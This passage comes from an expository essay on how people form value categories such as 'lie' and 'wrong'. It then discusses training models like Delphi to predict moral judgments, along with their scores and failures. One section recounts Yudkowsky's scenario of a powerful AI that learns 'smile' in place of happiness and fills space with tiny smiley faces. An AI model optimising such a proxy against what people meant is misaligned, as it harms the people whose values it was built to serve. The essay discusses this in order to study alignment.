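| A nurse mixes up two patients by mistake | yes | no | no | 2.97 |
| A golfer truthfully says who stepped on a ball | no | no | no | 1.06 |

The four stories in which the speaker disbelieves the statement score 2.6 points higher, on average, than the other four. The difference is 1.5 points for intent to deceive and 1.0 for actual falsity. Coleman and Kay reported the same order of importance.

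People asked to define a lie often say simply that it is a false statement, so the low weight of falsity is puzzling. Sweetser's *The definition of lie* (2012, first published in 1987) attributes this to people's simplified picture of conversation, in which speakers aim to inform and have good grounds for their beliefs. In that picture, only someone who knew better and wanted to mislead would make a false statement, so falsity would imply the other two elements.

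According to hellog (2016), a blog on the history of English that discusses the study, native speakers roughly agree on what a prototypical lie is and how far a remark departs from it, but the point at which a remark stops being a lie varies from person to person and case to case. The averages can't show how people split, because a score near the middle could mean that people firmly disagree or that they are all unsure, as with whether chess is a sport.

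The scores also fit a short definition, that a lie is saying what you believe is false. All four remarks that the speaker disbelieved scored above 4, the midpoint, and the other four scored below it, so someone using this definition would classify all eight as the average reader did. The definition doesn't explain why Moe's denial scored so much higher than the fan's excuse, but graded scores don't rule out a definition, as the case of odd numbers shows.

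The stories also differ in how badly the characters behave. The guest who praises the party is being kind, and some readers may have hesitated to call him a liar because they did not want to accuse him. With only one story for each combination, we can't separate the effect of that reluctance from the effect of the missing intent to deceive.

People's judgments also depend on which answers they can choose from. In 2015 John Turri and Angelo Turri described a man who, like the girl in the second story, says something he believes is false but that turns out to be true. When people could answer only that he lied or that he didn't, most said he lied. When they could also answer that he tried to lie but failed, most chose that. Alex Wiegmann and colleagues replied the next year that the wording of the answers had produced this result, and that people do count such remarks as lies when the answers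 are worded better. Whether a lie must be false is therefore less settled than the original ranking suggests.

Peeters (2018), in *(White) lies and (pieux) mensonges*, denies that lying is a universal category of thought and points out that Bislama, an English-based creole of Melanesia, has no strict equivalent of the verb "lie". This is a linguist's analysis of vocabulary, though, and people without the word might still sort Coleman and Kay's stories much as English speakers did.

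### When blue dots become rare

Value categories can also change while a person is using them. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, began with a category that carries no value judgment. They asked 21 Harvard students to judge 1,000 dots, one at a time, as blue or not blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For half of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50 per cent. For the others, it fell after 200 dots and reached 6 per cent by the 351st. These students began to judge some dots in the middle as blue, after earlier judging such dots not blue. The first group's answers hardly changed. In a later experiment, blue dots became more common, and people's idea of blue narrowed.

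The effect survived several attempts to prevent it. It appeared when the researchers told students that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when the share of blue dots dropped suddenly. In another version, the researchers told some students to give the same answer if they saw a dot again. Others got the same instruction and heard that the five most consistent participants would each win $10. Both groups still shifted. The statistic that measured the shift was 22.0 without any instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the prize. The instruction alone therefore did not reduce the shift, but with the small prize the shift was about 30 per cent lower than without any instruction.

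Levari and colleagues then asked 48 students to decide whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. As faces from the threatening half of the range became rare, the students began to judge faces near the middle as threats.

For the last experiment, the researchers wrote 381 short proposals for studies on human volunteers, and 361 people recruited online rated whether each study should go ahead, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). The researchers kept 273 and sorted them by average rating. One ethical proposal was to ask volunteers to list cities they would like to visit. One ambiguous proposal was to give them a plant that would make them itch and tell them it was a remedy for itching. Another 84 students, acting as an ethics board, then approved or rejected 240 proposals each. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, students became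 more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

The researchers counted a proposal as ambiguous if its average rating was between 4 and 6, so raters on the whole leaned towards allowing the proposals that students came to reject. They also kept the proposals whose ratings varied least, which left out many of the most divisive ones. An experiment with more divisive proposals might show a larger or less consistent shift.

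Levari and colleagues say that the concepts expanded when they "should not have", but they also accept that there is no objectively correct answer about whether a proposal is acceptable. The expansion could even be an improvement if the students had been too lenient at first. But a proposal's chances of approval depended on which other proposals the student had recently read, and that is hard to defend.

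### Why the boundary moves, and when it doesn't

The exemplar model from the dot-pattern experiments predicts the opposite result. Suppose an ambiguous dot is equally similar to every dot in memory. The model gives "blue" a probability of 50 per cent after 50 blue dots and 50 purple ones, but only 6 per cent after 6 blue and 94 purple.

Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe an explanation that does better, the range-frequency theory of the psychologist Allen Parducci. It assumes that people judge an item partly by its place between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among recent items:

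judgment = w × place in the range + (1 − w) × rank

Here w is the weight that a person gives to the range. Suppose the dots lie on a scale from 0 (purplest) to 100 (bluest), and one dot is at 45. When all colours are equally common, 45 per cent of dots are less blue, so its place in the range and its rank are both 45. If only 6 per cent of dots come from the blue half, its rank rises to about 85. With w at one half, the judgment rises from 45 to 65, and someone who calls anything above 50 blue will now call this dot blue. The theory also predicts that adding some extremely blue dots will counteract the shift, because the dot will then lie lower in the range. If the scale ran to 200, the judgment would be about 54. Levari reported in 2022 that adding more extreme examples of the rare category reduced or removed the effect.

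Telling people the right answer reverses the shift. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, analysed the answers of 51 people who judged dots online with and without feedback, while the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 per cent. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the original experiments, but with feedback they called fewer blue. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice that they seldom say "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms. The same reversal appeared with bumpy and rounded shapes, although people who had feedback first did not widen the category afterwards.

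Mistakes in applying categories that carry a value judgment are especially likely to go uncorrected. An experimenter can decide where blue begins and correct people who get it wrong, but members of an ethics board seldom learn whether they were right to reject a proposal.

Feedback may also explain why a computer model failed to reproduce the effect. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network with a short-term memory on a similar task. It favoured the common category and identified only 61 per cent of the rare items. They conclude that simple learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human shift. But the network learned from correct labels, and people who were given the correct answers shifted in the same direction as the network.

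Other researchers have replicated the colour effect, though not always. A 2025 conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports two successful replications, and evidence that changing how common the colours are also changes how similar they look. In March 2026, the psychologist Lukas Röseler wrote that a student of his had failed to replicate the first experiment online. His comment, on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that invites researchers to repeat the original work, gave no sample size or results, so it is weak evidence until someone publishes the details.

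There is less evidence on judgments that involve values. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues tested judgments of colours and ethical decisions, and found that older adults' judgments shifted less than younger adults', partly because older adults tended to repeat their previous answers. In a 2022 experiment with 419 young women, those who saw thin bodies more and more often became more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, tried this with 201 women and found no reliable shift. The difference was in the expected direction, and the replicators attribute the result to the design, which included very few ambiguous bodies. Albrecht and Spektor add that the effect seems to occur for women's bodies but not men's, which a theory based only on range and rank would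 not predict.

### Not a true scientist

Membership in some categories depends partly on a value. Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman argued in 2013 that words such as "scientist" and "artist" express dual character concepts, which combine a set of concrete features with an abstract value that those features serve. A scientist, for example, runs experiments and analyses data to find out the truth.

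People can judge membership by either half of such a concept. If a woman works in a laboratory and publishes results but only looks for evidence that suits her sponsors, people will agree that she is a scientist in one sense but say that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, she isn't one. They can reach the reverse verdict about someone who has never worked in a laboratory but tests every belief against the evidence. In their last experiment, Knobe and colleagues made up new concepts with the same structure to see whether people would treat them the same way.

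Like the familiar-looking liquid on Twin Earth, the woman in the laboratory clearly meets one criterion and clearly fails the other, so she is not a borderline case. Suppose she scores 9 out of 10 on the concrete features and 1 on the value. Her average is 5, and a bookend might also score 5 for its resemblance to furniture. A model that combines everything into a single similarity score, such as Hampton's threshold model, would treat the two alike. Her case is closer to criterial vagueness, in which people switch between criteria or disagree about them. But one person judging her applies both criteria at once and treats the value as the deeper one.

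According to *Dual Character Concepts in Social Cognition* (2017), the value in a dual character concept is a commitment to fulfil the role's basic function in its ideal form. This differs from the ideals that determine which diet foods are the best examples of their category. A diet food with too many calories is a poor example, but there is no deeper sense in which it isn't a diet food.

Critics think the evidence is about words, not a special kind of concept. Phillips and Plunkett (2023) report three studies suggesting that much more general features of language explain why people accept sentences of the form "in one sense she is, but ultimately she isn't". Keiser argues in *Dual Character Concept Terms* that the words have two related meanings, and cites French and Spanish, which mark the difference through grammar or wording. If Keiser is right, people who argue about whether the woman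 is a scientist may mean different things by the word, though they would still be disagreeing about which meaning deserves the respect that goes with it.

The word "lie" may work differently from "wrong". Coleman and Kay's three elements of a lie are that the statement is false, that the speaker believes it is false, and that the speaker intends to deceive. These are facts about a statement and a speaker, and the disapproval seems to follow from them. With "wrong", it is much less clear which facts the disapproval follows from.

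### An agent who harms a victim

In their theory of dyadic morality, Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein suggest that people judge how wrong an act is by comparing it with a template in which someone intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. Kicking a child matches the template closely. Taking paper clips from a large company matches it poorly, because the victim hardly suffers, so the theory predicts that people will judge it much less wrong. The template serves as a prototype, and an act can count as wrong without having every element.

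Some of the evidence resembles Rosch's. When Schein and Gray asked people to name an immoral act, both liberals and conservatives mostly named harmful ones such as murder, much as people asked for birds name robins first. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward reported in 2014 that people also perceive victims in acts that seem to have none. They did so even under time pressure, and the acts brought harm to mind even when nobody asked about it, so people don't seem to invent the victim afterwards to justify their verdict.

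The usual objection to the idea that harm makes an act seem wrong is that people also condemn harmless taboo acts. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2021) discusses cases such as consensual incest and eating the flesh of someone already dead. People keep condemning these acts even when they can't give a reason, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. If the idea were right, people should stop condemning an act when the story rules out harm.

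Gray and Schein can reply that people don't accept that the acts are harmless, whatever the story says. Edward Royzman and colleagues found some support for this in 2015. Most people who condemned a story about incest doubted that the incest could have been harmless. But this reply makes the theory harder to test. If harm means whatever harm people perceive, they may perceive it because they already think the act is wrong. Perceiving harm quickly doesn't rule this out, since people can also feel immediately that an act is wrong. To show that perceived harm comes first, researchers would have to change how harmful people think an act is without changing anything else that might make it seem wrong.

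McHugh and colleagues explain the taboo cases without a template. They think people learn to call an act wrong by repeatedly encountering it in situations where someone treats it as wrong. A person who has learned that hitting and kicking are wrong may later form the broader category of causing harm. On this view, harm is a generalisation from learned cases, and people can also learn that acts unrelated to harm are wrong. Few people ever discuss incest at length, so people learn that it is wrong without learning any reasons. McHugh and colleagues compare this with people who struggle to explain why they would or wouldn't call an imagined creature a cat.

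An exemplar model would handle the taboo cases similarly. A story about harmless incest resembles other cases of incest in almost every respect, and everyone has stored those cases as wrong. The predictions of the template theory and the exemplar model would differ most for a new kind of act that does serious harm but resembles nothing people have learned to condemn.

### From stored concepts to ethics

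In 1993 the philosophers Stephen Stich and Alvin Goldman each drew conclusions about ethics from the psychology of concepts. As McHugh and colleagues recount, both rejected the classical view of moral concepts. Goldman proposed that people judge right and wrong by stored instances, while Stich left it open which theory should replace definitions. The argument that their work suggests goes like this:

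1. Moral philosophers since Plato have looked for definitions, meaning conditions that all wrong acts meet and no other acts do.
2. They test a definition against their own judgments about particular cases, and give it up when a case goes against it.
3. Those judgments depend on what a person has stored about the concept.
4. People store moral concepts as prototypes or exemplars.
5. Judgments made by comparison with prototypes or exemplars will not fit any definition of this kind.
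6. So every definition will meet counterexamples, and the search for one is misguided.

Most of the support for the fourth premise comes from categories other than moral ones. The direct evidence comes from a few kinds of study, including eight stories about lying, ratings of how harmful and how wrong various acts are, and experiments on the ethics of research proposals. Studies of dual character concepts mostly concern social roles. None of these studies taught people a moral category and then tested them on new cases chosen to separate prototypes from exemplars, as Medin and Schaffer did with their figures. McHugh and colleagues, who reject fixed prototypes and exemplars, also rely heavily on other categories. Their examples include things to pack in a suitcase and an experiment in which people were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats after reading about a sinking boat.

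The findings may carry over to moral categories, since the boundary of "unethical" moved in much the same way as the boundary of "blue". But people argue about whether an act is wrong, give reasons and change their minds, which they rarely do when classifying objects such as bookends. They may store those reasons too. Someone who has learned that lying is wrong because it betrays trust can judge a new kind of deception by asking whether it betrays trust, even if it doesn't resemble any lie they remember.

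The fifth premise is too strong. Suppose that people added up points for Coleman and Kay's elements, with 2.6 for disbelief, 1.5 for intent and 1.0 for falsity, and called a remark a lie if it scored at least 2.6. Intent and falsity together score only 2.5, so a remark would count as a lie exactly when the speaker disbelieved it. These people would be using a weighted prototype, yet a one-line definition would describe all their judgments. With more features, a definition can become useless. If an act counts as wrong when it has at least five of ten features, no feature is necessary, and 252 different sets of five are each sufficient. The premise is therefore true of some prototypes and false of others, and we would need the weights and the cut-off for "wrong" to know which kind it has. People may also differ in their cut-offs, in which case no single definition would fit everyone.

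Even if all five premises were true, a defender of definitions could say that how people store a concept does not settle what it applies to. People recognise water by its look, taste and source, and they think of even numbers partly in terms of good examples such as 2 and 4, yet there is a correct account of what water is made of and a correct definition of an even number. There might also be a condition that all wrong acts meet, even if nobody has it stored in memory. The prototype would then be a rough way of spotting wrong acts, and the counterexamples would show that people sometimes misjudge whether an act is wrong.

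This reply works for even numbers because arithmetic fixes what "even" means, regardless of which numbers people find typical. It is less clear what could fix the meaning of "wrong". A legislature can define perjury, but its definition can be unjust. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of human judgment can say that those facts fix the meaning. But philosophers usually test their definitions against judgments about cases. A philosopher who attributes every judgment that conflicts with a definition to the influence of a prototype needs some other reason to trust the judgments that agree with it.

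## Training a model on moral judgments: what a learner can reproduce

Researchers who train a model to predict moral judgments usually count every departure from those judgments as an error, whereas a philosopher can reject a judgment she thinks is mistaken and say why. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021, is a good case for studying what such training achieves, because its makers published its data, scores and many of its mistakes.

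### A textbook of judgments

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built Delphi from a language model with 11 billion adjustable weights. Delphi takes a short description of an action, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and outputs a label and a phrase, here "bad" and "it's bad". The label can also be "good" or "discretionary", the latter meaning the choice is up to the person.

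They trained it on 1.7 million examples, which they call the Commonsense Norm Bank. About 87 per cent come from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry. Its makers collected everyday situations from places such as the advice column Dear Abby and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Online workers then wrote rules about the situations, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. The workers were mostly educated, white Americans.

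The number of separate judgments is much smaller than 1.7 million. Another source, Moral Stories, supplies 144,000 examples but only 24,000 actions, because each action appears in six forms, as a statement and as a question, with more or less background. The researchers made another 478,000 examples from the workers' rules, reversing some of them ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others"), and trained the model to agree or disagree with each. A third source, ETHICS, deliberately left out divisive questions such as mercy killing.

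### How often Delphi was right

The researchers tested Delphi on Norm Bank examples that they had kept out of training. They compared it with GPT-3, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2020, after showing that model 30 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under four ways of scoring. The last column shows the score for always giving the most common label.

| What counted as correct | Delphi | GPT-3 | Commonest label |
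|---|---|---|---|
| Same label out of good, discretionary and bad | 80.4 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| Same label out of bad and not bad | 93.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| Agreed or disagreed correctly with a moral statement | 98.0 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Online workers found the written judgment plausible | 91.2 | 83.9 | – |

Delphi's reported overall score, 92.8 per cent, is the average of two plausibility scores, the 91.2 in the last row and 94.3 for its written replies to moral statements. Plausibility is a lenient standard because two different answers can both be plausible. One person may call lending a neighbour a ladder good, and another may call it optional. Workers accepted 84 per cent of GPT-3's written judgments, although it matched the three-way label only half the time.

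Delphi's makers also wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple actions. Ignoring a phone call from a friend is "rude", for example, but ignoring one from a friend "with whom I just had a fight" is "ok". Delphi judged 88.7 per cent of the situations correctly, compared with 75.4 per cent for GPT-3 at its best. Delphi had therefore learned more than a fixed judgment for each verb.

### Drums at half past twelve

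Small changes of wording could reverse Delphi's answer. It labelled practising drums at noon or 12:15 "okay" but at 12:30 "rude". It labelled torturing a cat "in secret" as "cruel" but torturing one "if others don't see it" as "okay". People also change their answers from one occasion to the next, but mainly about borderline items rather than clear ones like torturing a cat.

Unusual situations caused other errors. Delphi labelled performing genocide "if it creates jobs" as "okay". The magazine Nautilus reported that "becoming a robot" was "bad" but "becoming a cyborg" was "acceptable". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) later noted in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that the Norm Bank contained too few trade-offs like the genocide example. This is unsurprising, because people writing about everyday life have no reason to discuss them. Creating jobs usually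 goes with praiseworthy acts, so the phrase probably pushed the answer towards approval, much as elephant skin pushed image networks towards "elephant".

The high scores on held-out examples are consistent with these failures because those examples came from the same collections as the training examples and so mostly tested interpolation.

### A verdict or a survey

Delphi's makers describe it as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it predicts what people think is wrong without claiming that those people are correct. Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, reply that it is an inconsistent model of normative ethics, which concerns how people ought to act. They argue that a description of people's views should include their disagreements, so a system that pools conflicting judgments and issues one verdict is choosing between views instead of describing them.

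Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported the moral opinions of thousands of people since 1981 without endorsing them. The comparison is unfair because a survey might report that 70 per cent of people think an act is wrong, whereas Delphi outputs "it's wrong", and a user can't tell whether nearly everybody agreed or only a slim majority did. The critics are right about this, although changing the output would largely meet their objection.

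The critics' worry about inconsistency is weaker. Jiang and colleagues point out that moral philosophers also begin with conflicting judgments and try to work towards consistent principles. That is a good reason to accept inconsistent inputs, but it doesn't justify the inconsistent answers about the cat, which nobody had tried to reconcile.

### Newer language models

The 2025 paper adds two general language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 79.4 and 79.5 per cent on the Norm Bank without any examples, compared with Delphi's 92.8. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that general training is not enough to predict people's moral judgments fully. But GPT-3, an older and weaker model, scored 82.8 per cent after seeing 30 examples, so some of Delphi's lead probably comes from knowing how these particular workers used the labels. OpenAI has also replaced both models several times since,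 so we can learn little about current models from these scores.

Models can reproduce people's biases as well as their considered views. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the model is supposed to predict.

### Fifty actions

We can ask whether a model groups actions as people do, rather than how many judgments it has seen. Suppose a learner knows people's scores for two actions, from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good), and must predict the score for refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. A simple method is to average the known scores, weighting each by how similar its action is to the new one. The scores and similarities here are invented.

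| How the learner measures similarity | To stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper (score 5) | To paying for a cup of coffee (score 90) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning | 0.8 | 0.2 | 22 |
| By shared words | 0.2 | 0.8 | 73 |

Both learners have the same two examples, but only the first would predict that refusing to pay is wrong.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this idea with 50 short descriptions of actions, including the three above. They asked 200 people how similar the actions were, covering all 1,225 pairs, and another 200 to rate the actions on one of ten scales, such as morality, honesty or fairness. They also had 20 language models score the similarity of the same pairs. The correlations between the models' scores and people's ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the closest model matched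 people only moderately.

Each model's similarities went into a simple learning program. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions, drawn from 25 of the 50, and received roughly the average human score for it. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

Models with more human-like similarities chose better-rated actions in this second stage. The correlation between how human-like a model's similarities were and the average score of the actions it chose was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. For the difficulty of an action, it was −0.24, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing it. The correlation for morality rose to 0.77 when the researchers compared only similarities between trained and new actions, which makes sense because those similarities are used to extend known scores to new actions.

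When the program used people's own similarity judgments, the new actions it chose had an average morality rating of 71 out of 100, and people rated about 18 in 1,000 of them below 50. With a deliberately bad measure of similarity, which compared only the lengths of the descriptions, the average was 52, and people rated 438 in 1,000 below 50.

These results support the claim that human-like similarity helps a learner generalize, but they don't show that it reduces the number of examples needed. In the experiment with human ratings, every program had 1,000 rounds to learn 25 actions, or 40 per action, so speed hardly mattered. Wynn and colleagues measured speed in a simulation, where programs with more accurate similarities tried fewer actions before they learned the scores (correlations of −0.66 to −0.77). But the researchers had calculated the correct similarities from the scores, so a program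 with perfect similarities in effect already had much of the information it was supposed to learn.

The researchers also gave the task to nine chatbots, including GPT-4o and several Llama models. Most of them made less than one immoral choice on average, which left little variation for similarity to explain, and its correlation with their scores was only 0.1. The actions come from ETHICS, which has been public since 2020, so the chatbots' training data may have included the originals.

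### Why examples might not be enough

Delphi's mistakes could be the ordinary faults of an early system. There is also a general argument that no set of labelled examples can fix the boundary of a value category, however good the learner:

1. In clear cases, people's judgments agree on an answer.
2. In borderline cases, they supply a spread of answers.
3. In cases unlike any of the examples, many rules that fit the examples equally well give different answers.
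4. People extend a category to such cases by using goals and theories that the examples don't show.
5. So examples alone do not determine how a value category applies to new cases.

Clear cases leave little to dispute and are easy to learn. A smaller version of Delphi reached 86.9 per cent accuracy after training on about 1,400 examples, 0.1 per cent of the Norm Bank. Training on the rest added about six percentage points.

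For borderline cases, a learner can reproduce the spread of people's answers, as the networks trained on CIFAR-10H did for photographs. The same method should work for moral judgments, though Delphi gives only one verdict, and its makers list distributions of moral opinion as an open problem. But, as with chess, the spread alone doesn't show whether people are all unsure or firmly divided, so a learner would also need repeated answers from the same people to tell the difference.

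A count of the possible rules illustrates the third premise. Coleman and Kay's three features of a lie (falsity, disbelief and intent to deceive) give eight kinds of remark. Suppose a learner has seen only full lies, with all three features, and honest truths, with none. Each of the other six kinds could be a lie or not, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the examples. Labels for all eight kinds would leave one rule. But if a fourth feature never varied in the examples, such as whether the speaker is a person or a chatbot, there would be eight more kinds of remark with no labels. Then 2⁸ = 256 rules would agree about every remark by a person, and any two of them would disagree about at least one kind of remark by a chatbot.

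Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, described a more extreme version of this problem in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. He was responding to a proposal that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then work to increase it. Because smiles and happiness go together in the examples, a machine could learn "smile" instead, and a powerful one might then fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky called categories like happiness magical because they seem simple to people, who overlook how much their own minds do to draw the boundary.

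A classifier can be right about almost everything it is shown and still give its highest score to something badly wrong. The tiny network in the first section gave a barrel a higher score for "cup" than any real cup. Yudkowsky's machine could make the same kind of error because it searches for whatever gets the highest score, which may be far from any example. A common reply is that no sensible learner would confuse a molecule with a happy person. That is probably true of today's language models when they label a smiley face, since they have read a great deal about happiness, but labeling one correctly doesn't rule out a badly wrong result from a search for the highest score.

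### What else a learner could use

Any learner favors some of the 64 or 256 rules over others, just as the kernels for predicting line lengths favored some patterns. If its preferences resemble people's, it will extend a category much as they do. In *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI* (2015), Kaj Sotala proposed building AI systems on this basis. He reviewed evidence that the human brain forms concepts by a fairly limited set of mechanisms, and suggested that a system with similar mechanisms might arrive at similar concepts of things like well-being and rights. He also listed obstacles, including that people learn concepts through their bodies and from one another.

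Wynn and colleagues partly tested this idea. Human-like similarity helped with new actions, but all 50 actions were everyday ones from a single dataset, so the new ones were not very different from the old ones. Shani and colleagues' findings on typicality are less encouraging.

A learner can also pick up goals and theories from language, as people did when they heard which subject the joggers taught. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of this in Delphi-Hybrid. The system breaks a situation into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child", and collects Delphi's label for each part and for several paraphrases. It adds labels from written rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral principles, such as "do not kill". It then chooses the final label that leaves the fewest contradictions among them.

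The hybrid system was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on morally extreme situations that the public had entered to try to make Delphi fail, but 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. Explicit principles therefore helped modestly where examples were scarce. The researchers had chosen which principles to include.

Finally, a learner can ask people for guidance. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who is not the Armstrong of the odd-number experiments, has proposed that a system should notice when features that used to occur together no longer do, work out the different ways of extending its old concept, and then act cautiously or consult people about which to use. The machine that learned happiness from smiles would stop and ask when it encountered a smile without a person.

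The Delphi work comes closest to testing the effect of asking people for further judgments with a second version, Delphi+. This version was also trained on answers to 78,131 questions that the public had put to Delphi, many of them about race, gender and other social identities. At least three workers checked each answer and corrected it if necessary. The researchers then tested both versions for bias on 8,094 sentences stating that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them and Delphi+ with 0.7 per cent. The two versions were about equally accurate on the Norm Bank.

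This shows that more answers in the right places help. It does not test Armstrong's proposal, because people chose the questions and the model did not detect that the cases were beyond what it had learned. Asking people also assumes that they have an answer. They may make one up on the spot when an act is unfamiliar, and the ethics experiment with changing proposals suggests that their answer could depend on what else they have just been asked.

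Learning from language, asking people, and starting with human-like similarity all give the learner something besides labelled examples. People don't learn what a lie is from labelled examples alone either. The argument's conclusion applies only to learners that have nothing but labelled examples, so these methods don't refute it, but it may matter less in practice.

### Now, after reflection, or in fact

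How much of this matters depends on whether the model should predict what people would say now, what they would say after reflection, or what is right.

The Norm Bank scores measure how well a model predicts people's moral judgments, specifically those of American online workers. The argument from examples is least troubling for this target, because researchers can check a doubtful answer about an unfamiliar case by asking people and counting their replies, including the disagreements. Delphi's answer about genocide and jobs was a wrong prediction of what people would say.

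The philosopher John Rawls, whose work provided the framework for Delphi, wanted something closer to the judgments people reach after reflection. In 1951 he proposed looking for the principles behind many people's judgments. By 1971 he thought the principles should also correct the judgments, with each adjusted until they fit together, a process he called reflective equilibrium. Delphi-Hybrid imitates a small part of this when it discards labels that contradict the others. But nobody compared its output with what people say after considering objections, so we don't know how well it predicts those judgments. If people dropped their bias against driverless cars after thinking it over, a model with the same bias would match their initial judgments but not their later ones.

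The human rights test compared Delphi's answers with a standard of what is right, taken from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead of from the Norm Bank. The researchers assumed that every group has every right and counted any disagreement as bias, whatever people might have said. Changing the wording to "should have the right" cut Delphi's disagreements from 1.3 to 0.2 per cent, so some of them may have come from treating the sentence as a description of the world, where poor people do not enjoy every right in the Declaration.

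Someone who believes in objective moral facts might argue that enough judgments could reveal what is right, just as the average of many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar is usually close even when individual guesses are far out. Jiang and colleagues mention this analogy without taking a side. Averaging works when errors are independent. If each of 1,000 guesses is typically off by 200 marbles at random, the average will typically be off by about 200/√1,000, or six. If everyone also guesses 100 too low, the average stays about 100 too low, however many people guess. Similarly, when most people accepted slavery, asking more of them would not have corrected the mistake.
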